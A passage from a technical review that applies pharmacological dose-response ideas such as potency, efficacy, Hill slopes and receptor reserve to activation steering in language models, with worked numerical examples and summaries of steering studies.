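where V is the variance of M over the tokens the model would produce, averaged over prompts. There is no term in α because training has already brought the loss to its minimum, so a tiny step in either direction costs almost nothing. Doubling a small dose roughly doubles the shift in the concept's log-odds but quadruples the cost.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved their large-dose limit for real transformers, not the simplified model. The later layers normalise their input, so what they add stays bounded however large α becomes. The added αv eventually outweighs everything else, and the logits approach those that v would produce by itself. The upper plateau therefore depends on which tokens v favours, and the target concept's probability can level off below the 100% it always approaches in the simplified model.

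### Tests on eleven models

The team then steered eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 with 8 billion, toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. The models' behaviour matched the single-token result well. Most of the tracked tokens rose and then fell, and a few dominated at α = 200. For joy, these included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The prediction about which tokens dominate was less accurate. The dominant tokens had the most extreme M when the team computed it from the final layer, but generally not from intermediate layers. The loss, measured on a million tokens of web text, was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at large doses, as the theory predicts.

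The S-shape for whole concepts was less reliable. The paper describes this prediction as partially verified, "more often true than false". Curves for joy were cleaner than curves for lying, and steering at early layers matched the prediction least well. At intermediate doses, the most likely next token was sometimes a full stop or a dash, and the output degenerated into punctuation before words related to the concept took over.

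One departure was a measurement error. When the team steered a small Gemma model toward evil, the curve rose early, dipped and then rose again. The early outputs contained words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge model had counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt, with examples of gloomy text that should not count, removed most of the early rise. The curve also depended on which model was the judge. Several instruction-tuned models gave similar S-shaped curves for the same outputs, while a small base model gave unreliable ones.

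### When the prompt moves the midpoint

If steering adds to the log-odds, anything else that adds to them should shift the steering curve sideways. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this with examples in the prompt. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and computed the probability of the persona's answer from the logits of Yes and No. Before each question they placed up to 128 examples of that persona's answers, and they steered with a difference-of-means vector at various strengths m. Their equation is a sum:

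log-odds = am + b + γNˢ

N is the number of examples, and s is less than 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. The constant b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering.

With invented values a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and s = 0.5, the steering midpoint is (6 − √N)/2. The table shows how the midpoint changes with N.

| Examples in the prompt | Steering midpoint | Response at dose 0 | Response at dose 1 |
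|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 16 | 1 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | −1 | 88% | 98% |

The steering curve has the same shape in every row of the table and shifts left as the number of examples grows. Without steering, the model is evenly split at 36 examples, and the persona's answer is more likely beyond that point. A dose of 1 lowers this crossover to 16 examples. With 64 examples, it takes a negative dose to bring the model back to 50%.

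Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four parameters for each persona and predicted responses at steering strengths left out of the fit. Predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. These results strongly support adding the two effects in log-odds. However, a correlation would not reveal a constant error in the predictions, and fitting averages over many questions may hide differences between the questions.

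The paper interprets the sum using Bayes' theorem, where steering changes the model's prior belief in a persona and examples supply evidence for it. The equation does not require this interpretation, because any mechanism in which the two contributions add in log-odds would give the same curves.

The sum also held only for strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Outside these ranges, the response no longer rose steadily with the dose. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

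### How the readout creates the shape

In the table above, a dose of 1 always adds 2 to the log-odds. The same dose raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points when the prompt has no examples and by 38 points when it has 16. The size of an effect and the shape of the curve therefore depend on the scale used to measure the response.

A probability cannot go above 100%, so, as with counted cases, steadily increasing a feature's strength eventually produces a plateau even if the feature's influence never weakens. If the same data form a straight line when plotted as log-odds, the plateau comes from the probability scale, but if the line bends, something in the model is limiting the effect, and normalisation is a likely cause.

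Log-odds, however, give great weight to rare events. An increase from 0.001% to 0.01%, which no user would notice, adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as an increase from 50% to 91%. Rates are therefore better for judging how often a behaviour will occur, though log-odds are better for studying how a feature acts on the model's computation.

Sampling also distorts the bottom of the curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues generated 384 completions at each dose. If steering raised the probability of a behaviour from 0.001% to 0.1%, a sample of that size would still contain only 0.4 cases on average, and the curve would look flat although the log-odds had risen by 4.6. The sampled rate also cannot simply be converted into log-odds, because a count of zero gives minus infinity. When the response is a choice between a few tokens, as in the persona experiments, researchers can avoid both problems by computing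 the probability directly from the logits.

The readout can even guarantee the shape of the curve in advance. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied how seven models represent time horizons, such as "this afternoon" or "in five years". At every layer they trained a probe, a linear classifier that estimates from the activations whether a prompt concerns a short or a long horizon. They then steered from short toward long with coefficients from 0 to 1, let the remaining layers run, and recorded the probability of "long" according to the final layer's probe. They fitted a logistic curve in the coefficient for each layer of each model and each of two kinds of prompt. The median R² over these 468 fits was 0.99999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

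The median midpoint was 0.33 when the prompts named a time and 0.47 when they only implied one. Gemma 2 had no midpoint between 0 and 1 on prompts that only implied a time, because the probe already gave "long" a probability of 93% before any steering. A logistic function of dose would put the midpoint at a negative coefficient, outside the tested range.

Part of the near-perfect fit comes from the probe. A probe of this kind computes a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + c, and passes it through a logistic function. If researchers steer a layer and apply the same layer's probe, the sum becomes

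w · (h + αv) + c = (w · h + c) + α (w · v)

This is linear in α, so the probability is exactly logistic, whatever the rest of the model does. Almost any direction v would pass this test, including a random one or a feature that no later layer uses. Gupta and Shenk ran this version as a control and called it "geometrically trivial". It could not distinguish a straight steering path from a curved one with the same endpoints, as the two results differed by about one part in ten million.

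Their main readout is a stronger test, because the change has to pass through the remaining layers before the final probe measures it. The good fit suggests that those layers transmit the change almost in proportion to the dose. But the last step is still a logistic function, and when the final layer is steered, no layers remain, so the main readout is the same as the trivial one. A change in the probe's output also doesn't show that the model would write anything different. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, they shifted activations along the difference between the short and long averages and found almost no change in the model's output probabilities. They could not tell whether this was a real property of the model or a defect in the run.

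A logarithmic dose is the natural choice for another curve in the same paper. The dose was the length of time named in the prompt, in ten steps from one day to 500 years, and the response was the projection of the activation onto the probe's direction. The projection rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. A logistic curve in that logarithm, which is a Hill curve plus a constant, fitted better, even after a penalty for its two extra parameters. Gupta and Shenk attribute the improvement to mild saturation at horizons of several centuries. A logistic readout cannot have caused this bend, because a projection has no built-in ceiling.

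## Potency and efficacy

Potency is how little of a drug produces a given effect, and it is reflected in the position of the response curve along the dose axis. Maximal effect (Emax) is a separate property, the height of the curve from baseline to plateau. Fentanyl is more potent than morphine because a much smaller amount relieves the same pain, but this does not show which drug can relieve more pain at its best dose. In its 2003 recommendations, drawn up by Neubig and colleagues, the International Union of Basic and Clinical Pharmacology (IUPHAR) calls potency an imprecise term that authors should always define further. Most authors define it by giving the midpoint of the curve, or EC50.

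Pharmacologists explain potency and maximal effect in terms of affinity, which is how readily a drug binds to its receptor, and efficacy, which is the capacity of the occupied receptor to produce a response. The midpoint and plateau can be read from a complete dose-response curve, but estimating affinity and efficacy requires a model of how the drug works. Researchers can therefore use midpoints and plateaus directly in steering experiments, but not necessarily affinity and efficacy.

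### From occupancy to efficacy

Clark (1933), in *The mode of action of drugs on cells*, described how different concentrations of acetylcholine inhibited a frog's heart and contracted one of its abdominal muscles. Both sets of results lay close to the curve

Kx = y / (100 − y)

where x is the concentration, y is the effect as a percentage of the largest possible effect, and K is a constant. This is the Hill equation with n = 1, and Clark used it to test the hypothesis that the effect is proportional to the share of receptors the drug occupies. Clark did not regard a good fit as proof. He drew curves from three quite different formulas and showed that they nearly coincided over much of their range, to within the usual error of pharmacological data.

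Some agonists have a lower maximum effect than others, however high the dose. If effect were always proportional to occupancy, agonists would differ only in affinity, and all would reach the same plateau at a high enough dose. *A Receptor Model With Binding Affinity, Activation Efficacy, and Signal Amplification Parameters* gives the example of pilocarpine, which acts on some of the same receptors as acetylcholine. Pilocarpine is a partial agonist, meaning that it can occupy all the receptors without fully activating them.

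In 1954 E. J. Ariëns assigned each drug an intrinsic activity, on a scale from 0 for no visible response to 1 for the full response of the tissue. Colquhoun (2005) describes this as "just the observed relative maximum response", so it depends on the tissue as well as the drug. Kenakin's *New concepts in pharmacological efficacy at 7TM receptors* gives the example of oxymetazoline, which produces the full response in one rat tissue but only a partial response in another, whereas noradrenaline produces the full response in both. Ariëns had pointed out that intrinsic activity describes the molecule only where response is proportional to receptor occupancy.

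R. P. Stephenson dropped the assumption of proportionality in 1956. Kenakin recounts that Stephenson tested a series of closely related compounds on guinea-pig intestine and found that compounds of practically equal potency produced different maximal responses. He concluded that agonists differ in a property besides affinity, which he named efficacy. In his theory, the response depends on the product of efficacy and occupancy but need not be proportional to that product. Efficacy has no upper limit. According to the glossary *In vitro pharmacology*, a drug with an efficacy of 1 produces half the maximal response of a high-efficacy agonist when it occupies every receptor. A drug with an efficacy far above 1 can produce the tissue's maximal response while most receptors are still free.

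Robert Furchgott refined the idea in 1966 by expressing efficacy per receptor. Kenakin notes that even this quantity depends on the tissue, but that the ratio of two drugs' efficacies does not. The ratio is reliable only if researchers measure both drugs in the same system and the response always rises with receptor activation.

### The operational model

Black and Leff, in *Operational Models of Pharmacological Agonism* (1983), started from the observation that response curves are commonly hyperbolas like Clark's. If binding also follows a hyperbola, they reasoned, the relation between occupancy and effect must be another one. Randáková, Nelic and Jakubík (2023), in *A critical re-evaluation of the slope factor of the operational model*, derive the resulting equation in two steps. Let A be the concentration of the drug, R the total number of receptors and B the number that the drug occupies.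 Then

B = R · A / (A + KA)

E = Em · B / (B + KE)

KA is the concentration at which the drug occupies half the receptors, so a low KA means high affinity. Em is the largest response the tissue can give, and KE is the number of occupied receptors that produces half of it. Putting the expression for B into the equation for E, and writing τ for R/KE, gives

E = Em · τA / (KA + (1 + τ)A)

This is again a hyperbola, with

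plateau = Em · τ / (1 + τ)

EC50 = KA / (1 + τ)

Black and Leff use τ as the measure of an agonist's efficacy in a given system. Its inverse is the share of receptors that the drug must occupy to produce half of Em. GraphPad, a maker of curve-fitting software, explains that the drug must occupy 10% of the receptors when τ = 10 and all of them when τ = 1.

The table gives three drugs with the same affinity, KA = 100 in some unit of concentration.

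| τ | Plateau (% of Em) | Midpoint (EC50) | Receptors occupied at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 33% |
| 10 | 91% | 9.1 | 8% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.99 | 1% |

Raising τ from 1 to 10 adds 41 points to the plateau. Raising it from 10 to 100 adds only 8 more, but lowers the midpoint about ninefold. When efficacy is already high, a further increase therefore shows up almost entirely as higher potency. Higher affinity also lowers the midpoint. A drug with KA = 11 and τ = 10 has a midpoint of 1.0 and a plateau of 91%. Ordinary experimental error could easily hide the difference between this drug and the one in the bottom row.

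A single curve cannot determine the model's three unknowns, Em, KA and τ, because it gives only a plateau and a midpoint. Randáková and colleagues explain that researchers must either determine one of the unknowns separately or fit several curves together, for instance from cells with different numbers of receptors.

### Receptor reserve and partial agonists

Since τ = R/KE, destroying 90% of a tissue's receptors divides τ by ten. For a drug that starts at τ = 100, the plateau falls only from 99% to 91%, and the main change is a ninefold rise in the midpoint. For a drug that starts at τ = 1, the plateau falls from 50% to 9%. The first drug has a margin that the second lacks, which pharmacologists call receptor reserve, or spare receptors. *Methodical Challenges and a Possible Resolution in the Assessment of Receptor Reserve* compares this reserve to inertia, because it is the system's resistance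 to a drop in maximal response as receptors are lost.

Furchgott turned receptor loss into a way of measuring affinity. Researchers record a response curve, permanently inactivate an unknown fraction of the receptors, and record a second curve. They then look for pairs of doses, one from each curve, that give the same response. Colquhoun (1973) classes this among the "null methods", which assume only that equal stimuli produce equal responses, whatever the shape of the relation between them. If a share q of the receptors survives, a dose A before the loss matches a dose A′ after it when

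A / (A + KA) = q · A′ / (A′ + KA)

With KA = 100 and q = 0.1, for example, a dose of 5.3 before the loss produces the same response as a dose of 100 after it, and 2.0 produces the same response as 25. Two such pairs are enough to solve for q and KA.

Morey, Belardinelli and Dennis (1998), in *Validation of Furchgott's method to determine agonist‐dependent A1‐adenosine receptor reserve*, used the method on guinea-pig hearts. They compared two full agonists, CCPA and R-PIA. CCPA was about three times as potent, with a midpoint of 44 nM (nanomolar, a unit of concentration) against 145 nM. Yet it had the lower affinity, with a KA of 734 nM against 288 nM, so using the midpoints as a measure of binding would rank the two drugs in the wrong order. CCPA was more potent because its efficacy was nearly six times that of R-PIA, which more than made up for its weaker binding.

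The simplest operational model does not quite fit the data from these hearts. The KA of R-PIA was about 2.2 times its midpoint, so the model would give a τ of 1.2 and a plateau at 55% of Em, but R-PIA was a full agonist. This mismatch does not undermine the comparison, because Furchgott's method does not require a hyperbolic relation between occupancy and response.

Even a direct measurement of binding mixes affinity with efficacy. *The affinity–efficacy problem* (Higham and Colquhoun, 2024) considers a receptor that can switch to an active shape once the drug has bound. E is the ratio of active to inactive receptors among those the drug occupies. The switch draws more receptors into the bound state, so the drug occupies half of them at a concentration of KA/(1 + E) rather than KA. If KA is 100 nM, this concentration is 50 nM for E = 1, 4.8 nM for E = 20 and 0.1 nM for E = 1000. Stephenson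 had assumed that occupancy depended on affinity alone. According to the IUPHAR recommendations, Furchgott's method also yields this combined constant, so "lower affinity" in the heart experiment refers to overall binding, not the binding step alone.

Whether a drug counts as a partial agonist also depends on the tissue. A drug with τ = 1 reaches half of Em, but in an otherwise identical tissue with 20 times as many receptors it has τ = 20 and reaches 95%. *Applications and limitations of fitting of the operational model* therefore warns that comparing maximal responses can mislead, since a partial agonist can match a full one in tissue that converts receptor activation into response very efficiently. Testing a reference drug in the same system helps to interpret a drug's response. In an example from Open Education Alberta, a new drug has only a weak effect in a test system, but it should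 still work well in patients if an established drug that works well in patients does little better in that system.

### What carries over to steering

The definitions of midpoint and plateau apply unchanged to steering if the tested doses reach the plateau and the output is still coherent there. They also apply when steering makes a behaviour rarer. For drugs that lower a response, some authors write IC50 instead of EC50. IUPHAR discourages this. *Affinity vs. potency and their constants Kd and Ki* (2026), a guide from Brazil's pharmacology society (SBFTE), agrees with IUPHAR but does not call the usage incorrect.

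When a curve never reaches its plateau, researchers can still compare potency by the dose that produces some fixed effect. *Genesis Steering*, for example, reports the lowest dose of each vector that flips a refusal. This measure can disagree with the midpoint, because a direction with a tiny maximal effect may have a very low midpoint but never produce the fixed effect.

Affinity has no evident counterpart in steering. A drug must bind to its receptor to act, and KA describes how much of the drug that takes. An added vector has no binding site, and if its direction has length one, the dose equals the rise in the feature's value. Without a KA, a researcher cannot use the equations above to calculate τ from a steering curve, so the midpoint only describes the curve for the behaviour, set of prompts and unit of dose used to measure it.

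Efficacy has only a loose counterpart in models. The nearest quantity is the change in log-odds per unit added to the feature, which depends on everything between the intervention and the output, much as τ depends on the tissue. It can also change with dose, so it is not a fixed property of the feature. When a steering paper reports high "efficacy", the word may refer to this quantity, to a high plateau or to the fact that the method works. *A critical appraisal of intrinsic activity, efficacy and intrinsic efficacy* finds the term confused in the pharmacology literature too, partly because authors also use it for agonist activity in general.

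Intrinsic activity is easier to transfer from pharmacology to models. It is the maximal effect of one direction divided by the maximal effect of the strongest known intervention on the same prompts.

Something like receptor reserve could arise inside a model. Suppose 20 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, all read a feature, and any five of them can produce the full behaviour. Ablating ten heads might then raise the midpoint but leave the plateau unchanged. A researcher who looked only at the plateau could wrongly conclude that the ten heads had no part in the behaviour. A probability readout can similarly hide differences in effect because it cannot exceed 1.

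### Three invented directions

Suppose a researcher steers a model along three directions and counts how often it advises the user to see a doctor. Without steering, the log-odds of this advice are −2, which is a rate of 12%. A "worry" direction adds at most 1 to the log-odds, and half of that at dose 1. An "illness" direction adds at most 4, but needs a dose of 16 to add half of that. Both increases follow Hill curves with n = 2. A "doctor" direction adds 0.5 per unit of dose, with no limit in the tested range. The table gives the rate of the advice, with the increase in log-odds in brackets.

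| Dose | Worry | Illness | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% (0) | 12% (0) | 12% (0) |
| 1 | 18% (0.5) | 12% (0.02) | 18% (0.5) |
| 4 | 26% (0.9) | 15% (0.2) | 50% (2) |
| 16 | 27% (1.0) | 50% (2) | 99.8% (8) |
| 64 | 27% (1.0) | 85% (3.8) | 100% (32) |

Worry has high potency but low efficacy. On the scale of rates, its midpoint is about 1.2 and its maximal effect is 15 percentage points. Illness is much less potent, with a midpoint of 16, but its maximal effect is 76 points. Ranking the two by midpoint therefore gives the opposite order to ranking them by maximal effect.

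Doctor has a midpoint of about 4.5 and a plateau of 100%. It levels off only because the measure cannot exceed 100%, whereas worry and illness also level off in log-odds.

A common summary of steering would miss most of this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a "steerability score" from earlier work by Tan and colleagues. The score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the mean logit difference at seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5. For the invented directions, a line fitted at doses 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 has a slope of 0.48 for worry, 0.50 for doctor and 0.02 for illness. By this score, worry and doctor are nearly equal and illness has almost no effect, though illness can add four times as much to the log-odds as worry. The slope is useful for describing small doses, but it cannot show whether a low score reflects a high midpoint or a low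 plateau.

A "hospital" direction with a vector of the same length as doctor's might contribute 1 to the log-odds per unit of dose, twice as much as doctor. Its plateau would also be 100%, and its midpoint would be about 2.2. On the scale of rates, the stronger effect shows up only as higher potency, just as greater efficacy does among drugs with a large τ. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, which compares steering in chat and agent settings, measures how far a curve moves along the dose axis because researchers can still estimate that distance when a ceiling makes a ratio of effects useless.

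Pharmacologists can stay below such a ceiling by using functional antagonism, in which an opposing influence keeps the tissue in the range where any change in stimulus still changes the response. Lew (1995) used this method in *Extended concentration-response curves used to reflect full agonist efficacies*. In steering, a prompt that discourages medical referrals could have the same effect. Suppose the prompt lowers the starting log-odds from −2 to −10, and the effects of prompt and steering add in log-odds, as Bigelow and colleagues found within a limited range of doses. At dose 16, doctor would then give a rate of 12% and hospital 99.8%, whereas both exceed 99.7% with the original prompt. This method is useful mainly when the response is a count of judged outputs and the researcher can't compute log-odds from the logits.

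The choice of prompt also changes intrinsic activity. With doctor as the reference for a full response, intrinsic activity is 0.86 for illness and 0.17 for worry. On a prompt where the model already gives the advice 88% of the time, the same additions to the log-odds produce values of 0.98 and 0.60. Illness now looks like a full agonist, much as oxymetazoline does in one of the two rat tissues, although its effect on the log-odds is unchanged.

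## Slope and variation between prompts

The steepness of a response curve can refer to at least three quantities, and the same data give a different number for each. None of them describes individual prompts, because a gradual average can come from prompts that each respond abruptly, or from prompts that respond in opposite directions.

### Three measures of steepness

The simplest measure is the slope of a straight line fitted to the responses over a window of doses, which gives the average change in response per unit of dose. For a curve that is logistic in the dose, the steepness k (the coefficient a in the earlier equations) is the change in log-odds per unit of dose. The Hill slope n is the change in log-odds per unit of the natural logarithm of the dose.

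For the invented "doctor" direction, the log-odds of the advice at dose x are −2 + 0.5x, so k is 0.5 at every dose. A line fitted to the rate of the advice at doses 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 rises by 9.6 percentage points per unit of dose, but a line fitted at doses 8 to 12, where the rate is already close to 100%, rises by only 2.5 points. A line's slope therefore means little unless the author also states the dose range and the scale of the response.

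The line's slope and k also depend on the unit of dose. Doubling the size of the unit doubles both. The Hill slope stays the same, because a change of unit only adds a constant to the logarithm of every dose.

A Hill slope is easiest to interpret through the ratio, given earlier, between the doses that produce 90% and 10% of the maximal effect, which pharmacologists call EC90 and EC10:

EC90 / EC10 = 81^(1/n)

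The 81 comes from the odds, which rise 81-fold, from 1/9 at the EC10 to 9 at the EC90. The ratio of the two doses is 81 for n = 1, 9 for n = 2 and 3 for n = 4. Researchers can also calculate n from the two doses, as n = ln 81 / ln(EC90/EC10). *Model of neural induction in the ascidian embryo* did this for a gene-expression curve that a Hill function fitted poorly. When the fit is poor, n only describes how wide the rise is.

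### When the Hill slope only measures the baseline

Suppose a curve is logistic in the dose, with steepness k and midpoint m:

log-odds = k(x − m)

If ln x rises by a small amount δ, x rises by about xδ and the log-odds rise by kxδ. The local Hill slope at dose x is therefore kx, and at the midpoint it is

n = k · m

A true Hill curve has the same n at every dose, but here n grows in proportion to the dose, so its value at the midpoint depends on where the midpoint lies. In the invented persona example, putting 16 examples in the prompt moved the midpoint from 3 to 1. This lowered the Hill slope at the midpoint from 6 to 2, even though each unit of dose still added 2 to the log-odds.

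For a logistic curve, the Hill slope at the midpoint depends only on the baseline. If b is the log-odds without steering, the midpoint m is −b/k, so the Hill slope there, k · m, equals −b. A behaviour with a baseline rate of 12% has log-odds of −2, so every feature that raises it has a Hill slope of 2 at the midpoint, whether the feature is strong or weak. A four-parameter fit treats the baseline as the lower plateau, which changes the local slope to about 2.5, but this slope also depends only on b.

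Before reporting a Hill slope, researchers should therefore check that the log-odds form a straight line against the logarithm of the dose. This graph is called a Hill plot, after the analysis of haemoglobin that Hill presented to the Physiological Society (Aronson, 2019, *When I Use a Word . . . A V Hill and concentration-effect curves*). If the log-odds instead form a straight line against the dose itself, k is the better summary.

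### What a Hill slope does not show

Even in pharmacology, the Hill slope n can give the wrong number of drug molecules that bind to a receptor. Weiss (1997), in *The Hill equation revisited*, argues that the equation does not describe a physically possible reaction for a receptor with several binding sites. The slope matches the number of sites only if binding at one site makes binding at the others far easier. Haemoglobin, for example, has four sites for oxygen but a Hill slope of roughly 1.7 to 3.2. Weiss recommends treating n as an "interaction" coefficient.

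A Hill slope of 3 in a steering experiment is not evidence that three components of the model act together, because the baseline alone could produce it, as could a threshold in a later layer. A high slope also does not mean that the behaviour relies heavily on the feature, since the steep rise may begin only at doses far above those that ordinary text produces. A low slope may come entirely from averaging across prompts.

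### Averages that hide switches

The hormone progesterone makes immature frog eggs (oocytes) mature, and the enzyme MAPK takes part in the process. The Ferrell lab at Stanford reports that average MAPK activation in a population of oocytes rises gradually with progesterone, along a Hill curve with a slope of about 1. But each oocyte has either all of its MAPK activated or none, even though it contains about 180 billion MAPK molecules and could in principle have an intermediate level.

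Ferrell and Machleder (1998), in *The biochemical basis of an all-or-none cell fate switch in Xenopus oocytes*, estimated that a single oocyte responds as steeply as a Hill curve with a slope of at least 35. At that slope, 13% more hormone raises the response from 10% to 90% of its maximum. The population curve is gradual because different oocytes switch at different concentrations. They traced the switch to a chain of enzymes that responds steeply on its own and a positive feedback loop around it. When they blocked the protein synthesis that the loop needs, many oocytes settled at intermediate levels.

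Prompts could behave in the same way. Suppose each prompt goes from never showing a behaviour to always showing it at its own threshold dose, and the natural logarithms of the thresholds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The pooled response at any dose is then the share of prompts whose threshold lies below it. In a normal distribution, 10% of values lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean and another 10% lie more than 1.28 above it, so ln(EC90/EC10) = 2.56σ. Since ln 81 is 4.39, the pooled Hill slope is

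n = 4.39 / (2.56σ) ≈ 1.7/σ

A pooled slope of 1 would then mean that σ is 1.7, so a prompt one standard deviation above the middle needs about 5.5 times the typical dose. A pooled slope of 2 would mean that σ is 0.86 and such a prompt needs 2.4 times the typical dose. In both cases the slope measures how much prompts differ, because each prompt's own curve is infinitely steep.

The pooled slope also hardly changes if the prompts respond more gradually. With σ = 1, prompts that switch outright give a pooled slope of 1.7, and prompts that each have a Hill slope of 4 give about 1.6. In any realistic experiment, the two pooled curves would be too similar to tell apart.

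Curves that are logistic in the dose flatten for the same reason. Suppose each unit of dose adds 2 to the log-odds of every prompt, but the prompts' baseline log-odds have a standard deviation of 3. The pooled rate then follows a curve with k of about 1, half the true value. With a more uniform set of prompts, whose baseline log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, k would be about 1.7. A researcher who compared the two pooled curves might conclude that the feature matters more in the second set, although it has the same effect on the log-odds of every prompt.

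Telling the two cases apart requires data on individuals. *Ciona Brachyury proximal and distal enhancers have different FGF dose-response relationships*, a study of gene expression in sea squirt embryos, calls the cases "switch" and "fade" and notes that real responses may lie anywhere between them. The size of the response among responders can help distinguish them. In *Stat5 Signaling Specifies Basal versus Stress Erythropoietic Responses*, the number of blood-forming cells that responded varied widely, but the signal within those cells stayed about the same, which suggested a switch.

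To test whether a steered model's prompts respond gradually and alike or switch abruptly at different steering strengths, a researcher could sample 32 completions of each prompt at the midpoint of the pooled curve and count how many show the behaviour. If the prompts respond gradually and alike, most counts will fall between 10 and 22 by chance. Counts clustered near 0 and 32 would instead indicate abrupt switching. Where the logits give the log-odds of the behaviour directly, the researcher can draw a separate curve for each prompt instead of sampling.

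### The steerability score

Averaging log-odds instead of rates avoids the flattening. If prompt i has log-odds bᵢ + aᵢx, the average over prompts is a straight line whose slope is the average of the aᵢ, however much the baselines bᵢ vary. The steerability score mentioned earlier works this way.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) introduced the score in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality and attitudes, and steered a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 chat model with difference-of-means vectors. They measured the response as the log-odds of the answer that shows the target behaviour against the other answer. They chose log-odds over probability because log-odds were likely to be closer to linear in the activations. The score is the slope of a line through the mean response, so it estimates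 an average k as long as the response is straight for multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5.

An average slope can hide prompts that respond in opposite directions. Tan and colleagues computed a slope for each question and found a wide range for every behaviour, including negative values. In several datasets, steering moved the model's answers away from the target behaviour on almost half of the questions. The slopes for some of the less steerable behaviours formed two separate clusters.

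The answer labels were part of the cause. The team randomised whether "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", stood for the target behaviour, yet steering often worked better with one label than with the other, and the favoured label differed between datasets. Suppose each unit of steering adds 1 to the log-odds of the behaviour and also adds 2 to the log-odds of "Yes" over "No". The slope is then 3 for questions where "Yes" is the target answer and −1 where "No" is. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the score is 1, which is the correct average effect on the behaviour, but steering makes the behaviour less likely on half of the questions.

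The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.77, so a behaviour's steerability seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. The ranking of behaviours also stayed largely the same with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged them, with correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although the scores were lower on average.

Joschka Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* investigates the source of this unreliability, using the same Llama model and 36 of the datasets. Braun calculated the score over the same multipliers and also counted the test questions on which steering at a multiplier of 1 lowered the log-odds of the target answer. This happened on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. The overall share stayed between 29% and 43% across seven ways of writing the prompts used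 to build the vectors, and none was clearly the best, so changing these prompts did not solve the problem.

If the slopes in a set of prompts are roughly bell-shaped, a third of them can be negative only if their standard deviation is about 2.3 times their mean. Authors often report the mean alone, which would hide this very large spread. Counting negative slopes ignores their size, so a share near 50% can occur either when the vector does almost nothing or when it has strong effects in both directions. A histogram of the slopes would distinguish these cases.

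Braun found two geometric properties of the training activations that predict reliability. One is directional agreement. Each training question gives a pair of activations, one with the target answer filled in and one with the other answer. The difference within the pair is a vector, and agreement is the average cosine between these differences and the final steering vector. The other is separability. It projects the activations for both kinds of answer onto the steering direction and compares the gap between their means with their spread:

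d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

For example, if the two groups have means of 1 and −1, d′ is 4 when each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 1 when the standard deviation is 2. Datasets with higher agreement or higher d′ had higher steerability scores and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. A researcher can easily compute both numbers before steering anything and use them as a warning. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction represents the behaviour well.

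The size of the dose may explain part of the link with the score. When the individual differences disagree, they partly cancel in the average, which makes the steering vector shorter. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Since the lengths of the individual differences were broadly similar across datasets, a multiplier of 1 moved the activations about half as far in the least steerable datasets as in the most steerable. A slope per unit of distance would show a smaller gap between datasets. The size of the dose does not explain why some questions moved the wrong way, because a longer vector would mostly push them further in the same direction.

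### When one slope is enough

One way to justify a single slope is to test the curve for linearity first. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 models along directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, at seven doses from −0.20 to 0.20 of the average residual-stream norm. The response was the model's expected rating, computed from the logits, on the matching part of a moral questionnaire. They fitted a line at every layer and accepted it only if the slope was positive, the p-value was at most 0.05 and R² was at least 0.90. They then chose the layer with the steepest accepted slope for each model and moral foundation.

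At least one layer passed for 68 of the 70 combinations. For the other two, care and authority in an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model, the team used the steepest layer without applying the filter, marked the results and left them out of its quantitative claims. The filter mattered because early layers sometimes gave steep slopes that were only noise around a poor fit. However, the 68 passes do not show that responses are linear in general, because each combination needed only one of the model's layers to pass.

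An R² of 0.90 is also a weak test of linearity. Suppose the response to these seven doses followed tanh(10x), where x is the dose. At a dose of 0.20, the response would be at 96% of its plateau, and the curve would be only 7% as steep as at zero. A line fitted to all seven doses would still pass, with an R² of 0.94, but its slope would be 5.6, little more than half the true slope of 10 at zero. Refitting the line to the five doses from −0.10 to 0.10 gives a slope of 7.9, and the change in slope shows that the response is curved. Yu and colleagues report R² values above 0.97 for care, fairness and sanctity in one Llama model, which leaves less room for such curvature.

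One slope is enough to describe the average effect if it stays about the same when the researcher halves the window, and if the window covers the doses that matter, such as the range of native levels. The slope then gives the average shift in log-odds for any dose in the window. It also describes the effect on individual prompts, but only if their slopes are similar. An average slope of 1 describes almost every prompt fairly well if the standard deviation is 0.2. If the standard deviation is 2, about 31% of prompts would shift in the opposite direction from the average, so the author should report the spread beside the average. Mixed-effects models can estimate both at once.

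## Side effects and reversals at high doses

Midpoints and slopes describe a feature's effect only while the model still produces usable text. Large doses usually damage the output. The measured response may then fall, or it may keep rising for reasons unrelated to the feature. Pharmacologists have a similar problem with toxic doses, so they plot a second curve for harm and compare it with the curve for the intended effect.

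### The therapeutic index and window

The usual comparison is a ratio:

therapeutic index = TD50 / ED50

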